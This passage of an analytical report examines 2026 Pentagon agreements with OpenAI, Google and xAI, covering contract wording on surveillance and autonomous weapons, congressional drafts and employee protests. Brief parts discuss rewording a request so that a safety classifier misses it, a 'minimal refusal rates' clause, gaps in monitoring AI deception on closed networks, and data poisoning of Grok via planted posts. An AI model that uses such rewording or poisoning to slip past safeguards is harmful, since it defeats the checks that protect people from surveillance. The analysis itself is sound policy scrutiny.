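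This answer is fairly strong where the law imposes a clear duty. An officer who tapped Americans' phones without a court order, or sent a drone to kill civilians, could go to prison, and a contract term would add little to that. The law also applies whichever company built the model, while a company's usage policy covers only its own models.

The assurance of "lawful use" is weak for purchased data because few laws govern such data. A ban on "unauthorized" surveillance does not cover surveillance the department has authorised. For weapons, the assurance depends on a policy the department is rewriting and on how the department defines human involvement.

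The Pentagon clearly wants more autonomy in its weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its leaders aim to have it operating in an initial form by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the goal is large numbers of cheap "unmanned capabilities". Many of these could be drones with human pilots, so the plan does not contradict the Pentagon's assurance. But one pilot per drone becomes impractical as the numbers grow, which will give the command good reason to want weapons that choose their own targets.

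### The response of Congress

Members of Congress began objecting before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic passed. A letter of 27 February, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), called the threats against the company "a chilling abuse of government power".

Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 23 March to ask how the department decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate", whether it uses AI anywhere without human oversight, and whether it analyses bulk data on Americans. She requested answers by 6 April. She also criticised the surveillance terms OpenAI had published, because words such as "intentionally" leave room for data that officials class as incidental. She objected that Hegseth had gutted the offices Congress set up to prevent civilian harm, which makes the department's internal safeguards weaker than they look on paper.

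Warren's letter of 6 July repeats many of these questions almost word for word, which suggests that the first letter got no useful answer. She wrote of the department's "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers". She also asked what safeguards the department had agreed with the eight companies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether Hegseth replied.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, focused on the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. He objected to the "compressed" timetable, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Gallego's office (2026) listed questions with a deadline of 26 June, including how the new version would keep autonomous weapons from killing American troops and whether an enemy might deliberately provoke an accident so that allies would stop letting American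 forces use their bases. In his letter, Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to civilian harm. These practical military concerns may persuade colleagues who are unmoved by arguments about civil liberties.

The most important proposal is in the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the human-judgment standard and the directive's review process into law. It also explains what human judgment involves, which the directive barely does. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record how it selected targets. The military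 would have to log failures and near misses in a central database. The draft would also bar AI from making the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Most of this comes from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly had introduced their own bills. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also have banned AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee left that ban out.

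The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it would change what a lawful-use clause permits. If the draft became law and the unit at the river skipped the review, the unit would be breaking a statute as well as department policy, so the clause would no longer permit the use. The department also could not undo the rule by reissuing a directive. The draft is weaker on enforcement, because it relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, and the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

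The draft would do less about surveillance. The Arms Control Association found the draft's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. The association describes no provision in the draft that would stop the Pentagon from buying the location records.

The draft is not law. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, but the Senate's version had only passed committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong limits. The two chambers do not appear to have agreed on a final text by early December, and negotiators could still drop the Senate's provisions.

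The Pentagon also needs Congress to pass a statute for its new combatant command, and its planners were to discuss the legal authorities with lawmakers by 31 December. The need for a statute gives Congress some leverage to ask for rules on autonomous weapons in return, though perhaps not much. In the memo that Vincent obtained, the planners wrote that if legislation did not come, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

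## OpenAI's agreement and its disputed text

OpenAI accepted the lawful-use clause but maintains that its agreement prohibits mass surveillance of Americans and directing autonomous weapons. Anthropic broke with the Pentagon over those uses. OpenAI appears to be the only one of the eight companies to have published any of its contract wording, so outsiders can check at least part of its claim.

OpenAI and the Pentagon began talks on Wednesday 25 February, according to the blog thezvi. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that Friday afternoon, as Anthropic's deadline approached, that a deal was emerging. Altman announced the deal that night, and OpenAI published extracts from the agreement the next day. A user boycott followed, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic's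 position.

By Monday 2 March, Altman was announcing extra terms on surveillance. He had gone back to Emil Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and he admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI still had time to fix the deal because its models were not yet running on classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

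### The terms published in February

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The last phrase might help OpenAI if its own filters count as such protocols. But it could just as well mean the Pentagon's protocols, and the extracts don't define it.

OpenAI also listed three "red lines", or uses it will not allow. The contract wording it published beside them is narrower in each case:

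| OpenAI's stated prohibition | Closest contract wording in February | A use that might fall between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other listed authorities | Analysing records bought from a data broker |
| Directing autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where a law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" | Directing a weapon that senior officials have approved to choose its own targets |
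| High-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores | No taking over of decisions for which the same rules require human approval | Making a serious decision that no rule reserves for a person |

The prohibitions in the left column are absolute, while the contract wording depends on rules that the government writes or interprets. For weapons, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to control each shot. If the department decides that no policy requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not restrict that weapon.

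The extracts put one part of the directive into the contract. Any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must go through "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic conditions before deployment. This gives OpenAI more than a clause requiring only lawful use would, because breaking department policy is not necessarily unlawful. But the extracts do not mention the two senior approvals that the directive requires for most autonomous weapons. They also bar the use of AI for domestic law enforcement, except as allowed by the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally keeps the military out of police work, and by other laws.

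OpenAI wrote that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its terms. The extracts support this only for the testing requirement, which cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. The sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy". If the Pentagon issues the new directive that President Trump ordered in June, OpenAI could insist on the 2023 testing standard, but the new policy would probably determine when a human must be in control.

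Thezvi collected legal opinions on OpenAI's claim, and almost all of them rejected it as it applies to the surveillance laws. Another clause could still hold the agreement to those laws in their current form. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that nobody can assess this without the full agreement.

### The March additions

OpenAI published two new sentences of the agreement on 2 March. The first bars the Pentagon, consistent with applicable laws, from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit" the "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

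The most important addition is the mention of commercial data. The February text covered only "private information", which Axios noted would have left location, browsing and financial records from data brokers available. The additions do not address weapons.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI did not publish a clause saying this. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, said he did not believe the provision was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work such as for the Iran war. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, thought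 a real exclusion would be in the contract, not in a tweet. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, told one questioner on X that she was not "obligated to share contract language with you".

Even a binding exclusion would leave gaps, because it names agencies rather than activities. Military commands have their own intelligence staff, and the February extracts include a paragraph on "intelligence activities". OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Cyber Command has shared a commander with the NSA, but it is a military command and probably falls outside the exclusion.

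The Pentagon's acceptance of these terms is puzzling. According to thezvi, which relies partly on unnamed sources, the Pentagon had insisted in its last talks with Anthropic on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. If that is right, it agreed on Monday to give OpenAI roughly what it had refused Anthropic on Friday. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and blamed Anthropic's "personal vendettas". The department's lawyers may also have thought that the new sentences conceded very little.

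### Testing the wording on one request

Carson tested the text by playing an "evil" Pentagon general counsel looking for ways around it. In one of his examples, a security office at a military command suspects a foreign agent of meeting someone in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The office has bought a set of phone-location records, and it asks the model who had a Samsung phone near 41st Street on 2 March.

As the Pentagon reads the law, the office may buy and search these records without a warrant. Tillipman sees two possible readings of "consistent with applicable laws." The phrase may limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, which would allow the search, or it may only reinforce a separate ban. She leans towards the first reading because the rest of the agreement also ties its limits to laws that the government interprets. But the second sentence specifically mentions commercial data, which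 the government may generally buy. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a contract with no effect, so a judge would have some reason to treat the ban as stricter than existing law.

The office wants one foreign agent, but the answer will consist mostly of ordinary people from Tulsa. The Pentagon could class their records as incidental collection and say that it did not collect them "intentionally". A former Pentagon official who worked on AI called that word "the get out of jail free card". Tillipman says it makes compliance depend on how officials characterise a task rather than on the task's effect. The excuse is weaker here than for a tapped undersea cable, because the office chose records about an American city and asked for names. The office knows that it will get Americans' records, but lawyers do not always treat knowledge of a result as intent.

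**"Deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring."** Carson argued that FISA uses "surveillance" to mean intercepting communications, so a search of purchased records would not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" both suggest following someone over time, and this request concerns a single day. That defence would be much harder to make if the office ran the same search every morning. Carson's reading of "surveillance" would also leave the words on commercial data with almost no purpose, since searching such data could never be surveillance.

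Carson suspected that the phrase "the Department understands" was weaker than a plain statement that the contract prohibits something. But the phrase might also work against the Pentagon, which would have to explain in court why its understanding of the clause had changed from the one it put in writing.

The ban protects "U.S. persons and nationals." In FISA, "U.S. persons" covers citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student living in Tulsa could fall outside the ban. The location records will not show which people it protects.

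The March wording probably forbids the search, if read as an ordinary person would read it. Carson himself thought it improved on current law if both sides carried it out in good faith, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock called it a "significant improvement" on surveillance. But a Pentagon lawyer who wanted to approve the search could make a respectable argument for it, and the office would have its list of names long before a judge considered the matter.

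OpenAI replies to such worries that its safeguards, the contract and existing law together ensure that mass surveillance with its models "cannot happen". Existing law is the weakest of the three. When a user asked whether the Pentagon could obtain or analyse commercial data at scale, Mulligan answered that it "has no legal authority to do this". But The Intercept pointed out that a declassified intelligence report from 2022 describes the Defense Department and other agencies collecting such data, and Senator Ron Wyden has exposed several of the Pentagon's programmes. Field, in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*, also objected that the law is not what Altman claimed. That leaves the March wording and OpenAI's technology as the protections against the Tulsa request.

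### What the technical safeguards could detect or stop

OpenAI wrote in February that it had not done classified work earlier because its safeguards were not ready. Some were apparently still unbuilt, since Fortune (2026) described the red lines as depending partly on technical systems the company "plans to build".

**Cloud-only deployment** means that the model runs in a data centre and not on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. This would stop the military from loading the model into a drone that has to find tanks by itself while the enemy jams its radio. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons are impossible without edge deployment. That seems too strong, because a model in a data centre could choose targets from video feeds and send the coordinates to weapons that fly there unaided, as long as the connection held. Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference,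 according to thezvi, because the models would run in the cloud anyway. The restriction has no effect on the Tulsa search, which is the kind of work a data centre does.

**The "safety stack"** is OpenAI's name for the protections it runs with the model. They include classifiers, which are separate programs that check for forbidden uses. A classifier could easily flag the Tulsa request as worded above. The request would be harder to flag if the analyst removed the city's name and asked only which device numbers appeared within certain coordinates. The same search of Tehran might be ordinary foreign intelligence, so the classifier has to determine whose data is being searched, often from very little information. If it is too strict, it will block legitimate work.

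OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. To do that, someone at the company has to see the alerts. Anthropic never had that visibility into how Claude Gov was used. OpenAI has not explained whether flagged prompts can leave the classified network or, if they must stay there, which of its staff could read them.

In thezvi's view, OpenAI wrongly presented its safeguards as an improvement on Anthropic's, which already included trained refusals, classifiers and engineers working with the military. That criticism is partly fair, but the California court later found that Claude Gov's monitoring software could not block an answer, so OpenAI's software would be stronger if it can block one.

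It is also unclear whether OpenAI may block a lawful request. Tillipman asks which provision controls if the safety stack stops something that the lawful-use clause permits, and no published text settles this. Altman told staff in early March that "you do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He seems to be relying more on the Pentagon's patience than on a contractual right. Yet if OpenAI writes the filter, the filter will apply OpenAI's reading of the red lines.

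Trump's June order against letting suppliers block or alter AI systems makes this harder. OpenAI's freedom to run and update its classifiers is consistent with the order only if the Pentagon has approved the filters and continues to approve changes to them.

**Cleared engineers** are the third safeguard. The contract amendment of 27 February, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit, provides for OpenAI to embed engineers who help government staff install and use the system. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, so an OpenAI employee might work at Central Command's headquarters during a war. An engineer that close to operations could well notice misuse that filters would miss.

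But the engineers' described job is to help the customer, and nothing published gives them authority to inspect or halt projects. They would see only the work that officials showed them, in a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. Secrecy rules would also limit what they could tell colleagues without clearances. In the Tulsa case, an engineer would probably find out only if the analyst asked for help or the filter sent an alert. OpenAI also promises to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop" but doesn't describe what they would do.

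OpenAI wrote that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman objects that termination comes after the misuse has happened. She also noted in March that OpenAI had not disclosed what kind of contract it had signed. Documents released since then suggest it was an "other transaction", because the classified work was added as an amendment to the company's June 2025 prototype agreement, which HigherGov lists as that type. OpenAI's power to leave therefore depends on negotiated terms that nobody has published.

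The safeguards may also not apply everywhere the models are used. TechRadar reports that the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which had a licence for the technology, while OpenAI's own terms forbade military use. Microsoft now has its own May agreement with the Pentagon. The contracts among the three, which are still secret, determine whether OpenAI's red lines bind the Pentagon when it uses the models through Microsoft.

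### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement that seemed to undercut the company's account of its safeguards. Under P00003, OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets", among other deliverables. The document defined the Mission Models as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". On 6 February, OpenAI and the government both signed another document that recorded OpenAI's agreement to P00003.

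The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. When asked whether the document was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide in Michael's office, suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the "correct document" would follow, but gave no date.

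OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the Pentagon proposed the phrase, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it before signing. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His statement is narrower because it covers only active contracts, and an earlier contract could have contained the phrase before an amendment replaced it.

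Both denials could be true. If the final P00003 left out the phrase, the 6 February signature refers to that version, and a records officer released the wrong file. Government offices do make such mistakes. But the first confirmation came from the Pentagon's lawyer, and releasing the right document would have been the simplest way to settle the matter. The Pentagon does not appear to have done so by early December, and OpenAI has not published its copy.

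The later amendment of 27 February, which covers classified networks, doesn't settle the dispute either. It has the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government blacked out all the text beneath it, so readers can't tell whether the amendment kept, changed or removed the definition.

Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". It may have meant that, but a military analyst has good reasons to want fewer refusals. An analyst trying to find a bomb-maker, for example, may need a model to summarise a captured bomb-making manual. Anthropic also adapted Claude Gov to handle classified material that its commercial models might refuse. The released passage does not specify which requests the Pentagon wanted counted. A low refusal rate on legitimate intelligence work is compatible with blocking OpenAI's three prohibited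 uses, but a low rate across all requests would put pressure on the company to allow those uses too.

The paper is at least good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, because OpenAI itself says the department proposed the wording. In February the department was asking for changes to the model's behavior as well as to the contract terms, which supports Tillipman's view that Hegseth's January order against "usage policy constraints" was also aimed at technical limits.

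The February amendment also contains a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. It might set out OpenAI's right to run its filters, or the Pentagon's right to supervise OpenAI. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it had received on Google and xAI. But the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so this is weak evidence that they have less oversight.

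### Whether the May agreement changed anything

No known term of OpenAI's May agreement differs from the earlier terms. OpenAI told the Associated Press at the time that it was the same agreement the company had announced around the start of March. The Pentagon said some companies were still finalising details but did not name them, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

It is less certain that the March additions took effect as published. Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the wording but had not formally signed it. In September Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI's "signed agreement" reflected its three red lines, but he did not quote the sentences on commercial data or mention the NSA. The public contract record does not settle the question, because the only changes listed by its last update on 31 March were a later end date and a one-dollar increase in value.

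## Google and SpaceX: two accounts of accepting the clause

OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety filters, while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks. Google signed its agreement for classified work in April 2026. xAI, which makes Grok and now belongs to SpaceX, had signed one in February. Neither company appears to have published its contract, so the public knows Google's terms mainly from one leak and knows very little about xAI's.

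### The reported terms of Google's agreement

Google signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), by amending a contract it already had with the Pentagon. The news site The Information reported the terms the next day, citing one person familiar with the matter. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) gives the main ones:

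| Subject | Reported term |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic mass surveillance | The system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" it "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Autonomous weapons | The same words, applied to such weapons "including target selection" |
| Right to object | Google gets no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions |
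| Safety settings | Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request |

### Whether the limits bind the Pentagon

The sentence on surveillance and weapons probably states only an intention. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, who pointed out that "should not" differs from "shall not" or "will not", and that it "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". On his reading, a Pentagon office would not break the contract by using Google's model Gemini for mass surveillance, even though both sides had called such use undesirable.

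Bullock's reading fits the rest of the reported text, since a company with no right to veto lawful decisions can hardly enforce a limit on lawful uses. Still, an official writing internal rules for Gemini might follow the sentence, and a judge might consult it if another term were unclear. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report that the agreement "imposes limits" on these uses, but that wording seems too strong.

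Even a binding version of the clause would leave a lot open. The words "without appropriate human oversight and control" can be read as applying to surveillance as well as weapons, which would allow mass surveillance as long as somebody supervised it. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice noted that appropriate oversight of weapons doesn't necessarily require a person to intervene between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons has the same weakness.

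Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it mentions target selection. OpenAI's published clause restricts directing autonomous weapons only where a rule already requires human control. A firm promise in Google's words would therefore have been stronger than OpenAI's.

The term on safety settings may matter more in practice. Suppose the intelligence office with ten million phone records asks Gemini to profile their owners, and a filter blocks the request. If OpenAI's discretion is real, the company could leave such a filter in place. Google would apparently have to help loosen it, because the Pentagon regards the purchase and the search as lawful. Bullock reads the term as an obligation to remove technical safeguards that interfere with a lawful purpose.

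The reported duty is to help adjust "settings and filters", but many refusals come from a model's training. Changing those could mean retraining Gemini, and it is unclear whether Google agreed to that. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Bullock also warned that OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract, so other passages may undercut its assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. That judgment is reasonable, though it compares a leak about Google's agreement with extracts that OpenAI chose to publish.

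Google told Reuters that it was providing "API access to our commercial models", partly on its own infrastructure, with "industry-standard practices and terms". An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. On the commercial service, those requests go to Google's computers, where the company can check them for misuse.

That is unlikely to happen on a classified network. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, resigned over the deal and described his campaign against it in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He guesses that Google installs servers inside a closed military system and that the military's software sends its requests to those servers. This would fit the offline cloud that Google already sells. If he is right, "API access" would be an accurate description even though Google could not see how anyone uses the model.

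Turner also raises a safety objection unrelated to the Pentagon's intentions. Developers look for signs of deception in a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. A closed military network will not, by default, have staff trained to do this. The military could train some, and he hopes it will.

### From Project Maven to the protests of 2026

Google had faced a similar dispute in 2018, when roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against its work on Project Maven and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google did not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Turner says these principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year.

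On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions, in an announcement co-written by Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. So when the Pentagon began asking for lawful-use terms, Google had no published rule against accepting them.

Employees tried to restore the limits. In late February 2026, about 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed Turner's petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed "basic red lines". More than 900 Google employees publicly urged the company to support Anthropic's position, The Decoder reported. On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent a letter to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

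The signatories of the April letter went further than earlier appeals by asking Google to refuse all classified work, including uses they might have accepted elsewhere. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they argued that Google cannot monitor its models on isolated networks, which leaves "trust us" as the only guardrail. Anthropic's experience with Claude supports the point about monitoring. But a complete refusal would have kept Gemini out of tasks that few people object to, such as summarising captured documents or planning supply movements. Turner signed the letter although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit.

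A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number of signatures had grown to around a thousand by early May. DeepMind staff in Britain also asked Google to recognise two unions, partly to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI. In a vote of one union's members at DeepMind, 98 percent backed the bid, according to Fortune (2026), though that figure doesn't show how much of the workforce agreed. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

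René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, resigned from Google and wrote that management had lost its "moral compass", according to Turner. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, also connects a director's departure with the Pentagon contracts. Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, followed in October. Liguori had been on leave since Google signed, and she objected to the company's existing military contracts rather than to a speculative AI apocalypse, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Dean left in August, but Turner acknowledges that no public information ties that departure to the deal.

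Google's employees had less influence than in 2018 for several reasons. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had made staff easier to replace and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists where they used to organise. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal by Google would no longer have kept frontier models away from the military. Google had also seen what the Pentagon did to Anthropic, and it holds many government contracts.

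The protests did have some effect on the Pentagon. Turner quotes a March New York Times report that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven. Their concern grew when Google researchers, including Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The officials feared that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out. That fear could help explain the term denying Google any veto, although nobody involved in the talks has confirmed this.

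### Management's answer

After signing the agreement, Google defended it in a memo to staff on 28 April. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the company had "proudly worked with defence departments" and would continue to, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. He also argued that staying engaged with governments on national security would help democracies benefit from responsible technology.

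Many employees were angry about how they had found out. Senior managers had told them for weeks that Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands, according to Transformer and Turner. Staff then learned of the deal from news stories that colleagues passed around. The nearest thing to an announcement was a note in that Monday's internal newsletter, in which Walker expressed support for a "consensus" on the lawful use of AI but did not mention a contract.

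Google mainly argues that it reviews such work case by case. At a staff meeting in January, DeepMind's vice president for global affairs, Tom Lue, described a "robust process" for testing whether "the benefits substantially exceed the risks", according to a Business Insider report summarised by Claw Times. Hassabis told the same meeting that he was "very comfortable" with the approach. In October Google told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies, EconoTimes reported. Those principles still call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

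The review sometimes stops a project. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg. A reviewer can see what a drone swarm is for, but under a contract for any lawful purpose, Google has to weigh benefits and risks without knowing the uses, as Turner objects, and it may never learn what they were. Kirsch similarly told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for military and classified settings.

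A better process was probably possible. Turner drafted 25 pages of contract language and rules for an internal review body. Each year, the body would have told all AI staff about any cases in which executives had overridden it. Hassabis referred the draft to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused such terms, so adopting them would have meant giving up the deal. It might also have exposed Google to a designation like Anthropic's. The essay takes that risk less seriously than an executive could.

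### Why SpaceX is on the list

SpaceX is best known for rockets and satellites, but the Pentagon most likely included it in the May agreements because of Grok, which SpaceX acquired with xAI. The Pentagon's release describes all the companies as AI suppliers and does not mention satellites or launches.

Nothing public indicates that the May agreement includes the satellite communications SpaceX sells to the military. The promise of "resources" in the release could cover almost anything, but the stated purpose is to run AI on classified networks. A satellite link might carry a soldier's question to a data centre where Grok runs, but the Pentagon could pay for that link under a separate communications contract.

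The combination does affect the argument about relying on one supplier, because by using Grok the Pentagon buys more from a company it already needs for other things. A supplier can also limit a military operation, as Musk did in 2022 when he declined a Ukrainian request to extend SpaceX's Starlink internet service to the waters around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The product and customer were different, but the refusal comes closer to the "operational veto" that Emil Michael feared than anything the government proved about Anthropic.

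### What xAI accepted in February

On 23 February a defence official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement for classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and Axios did not report any limits on surveillance, weapons or anything else. xAI did not respond to Axios' questions. The unpublished text may contain limits, but if so, xAI would have had good reason to mention them that week, when the industry was arguing about them.

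When Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum the next day, he could point to a frontier company that had accepted the terms. But officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether Grok could do everything Claude did.

xAI also seems to have been more willing than its competitors to work on weapons. It was the only frontier laboratory bidding in its own right for the Pentagon's autonomous drone software, Axios reported on 19 February. OpenAI's part in a bid was limited to turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and excluded drone control and target selection. This appears to be the contest that Google left after its ethics review.

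### How the military uses Grok

By June, Grok was running inside Maven, as Claude had before it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, disclosed this in a sworn statement for a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had brought against xAI over air pollution from gas turbines that power one of its data centres. The Justice Department argued that shutting off the power would threaten national security.

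News reports of Stanley's statement differ on Grok's role in the strikes on Iran. Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*, reports Stanley as writing that the chatbot enabled American forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story published by Space War, credits Maven as a whole with the same achievement and quotes Stanley praising the "operational efficiency" that the government version of Grok made possible.

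AFP's version is more plausible. The war began five days after Axios confirmed xAI's agreement, so the Pentagon would have had to install Grok, connect it to Maven and train people to use it in under two weeks. Press reports from those days name Claude as the model in use. Stanley was also writing in support of xAI's power supply, so the government had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable. The statement is good evidence that Grok was part of Maven by mid-June, but it does little to show that Grok had much to do with the opening strikes.

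Most of the other uses Stanley listed are less dramatic. They include writing reports, predicting supply needs, managing personnel, and testing plans against an enemy's likely positions. Grok did not join the Pentagon's general AI platform for unclassified work until 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

### Objections to Grok

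Doubts about Grok's reliability come mostly from its public version. In July 2025, less than a week before the Pentagon announced its first contract with xAI, Grok posted antisemitic comments on Musk's social network X and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the code around the model, which it said had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. Around the start of 2026, people also used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including minors, and xAI then restricted the feature.

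These episodes are limited evidence about the military version. If xAI's explanation is right, the July 2025 fault was in the public service, not the model's weights, so a separate copy on a closed network would not have inherited it. The images show poor safeguards against abusive users, which matters less when every user is a cleared analyst. But the July failure shows that xAI released a small change without noticing what it would do. A military customer has to worry about that with every update, because an analyst is much less likely to notice a subtle slant in an intelligence summary than praise for Hitler.

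One security concern is that Grok is trained partly on posts from X, where anyone, including people working for a hostile government, could plant large amounts of text to try to influence a later version of the model. Every model trained on the open internet carries some of this risk. The Pentagon's security reviews would not reveal a planted bias, so only testing the model's answers could find it.

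The Pentagon has answered by pointing to Grok's usefulness. In September Michael said military users of Maven had found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude, Vincent reported. Speed helps someone who needs a summary during an attack. But neither that remark nor Stanley's praise for efficiency shows how often Grok is wrong, and after the school strike in Minab, errors are the more serious worry for a targeting system.

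### How far the two agreements can be compared

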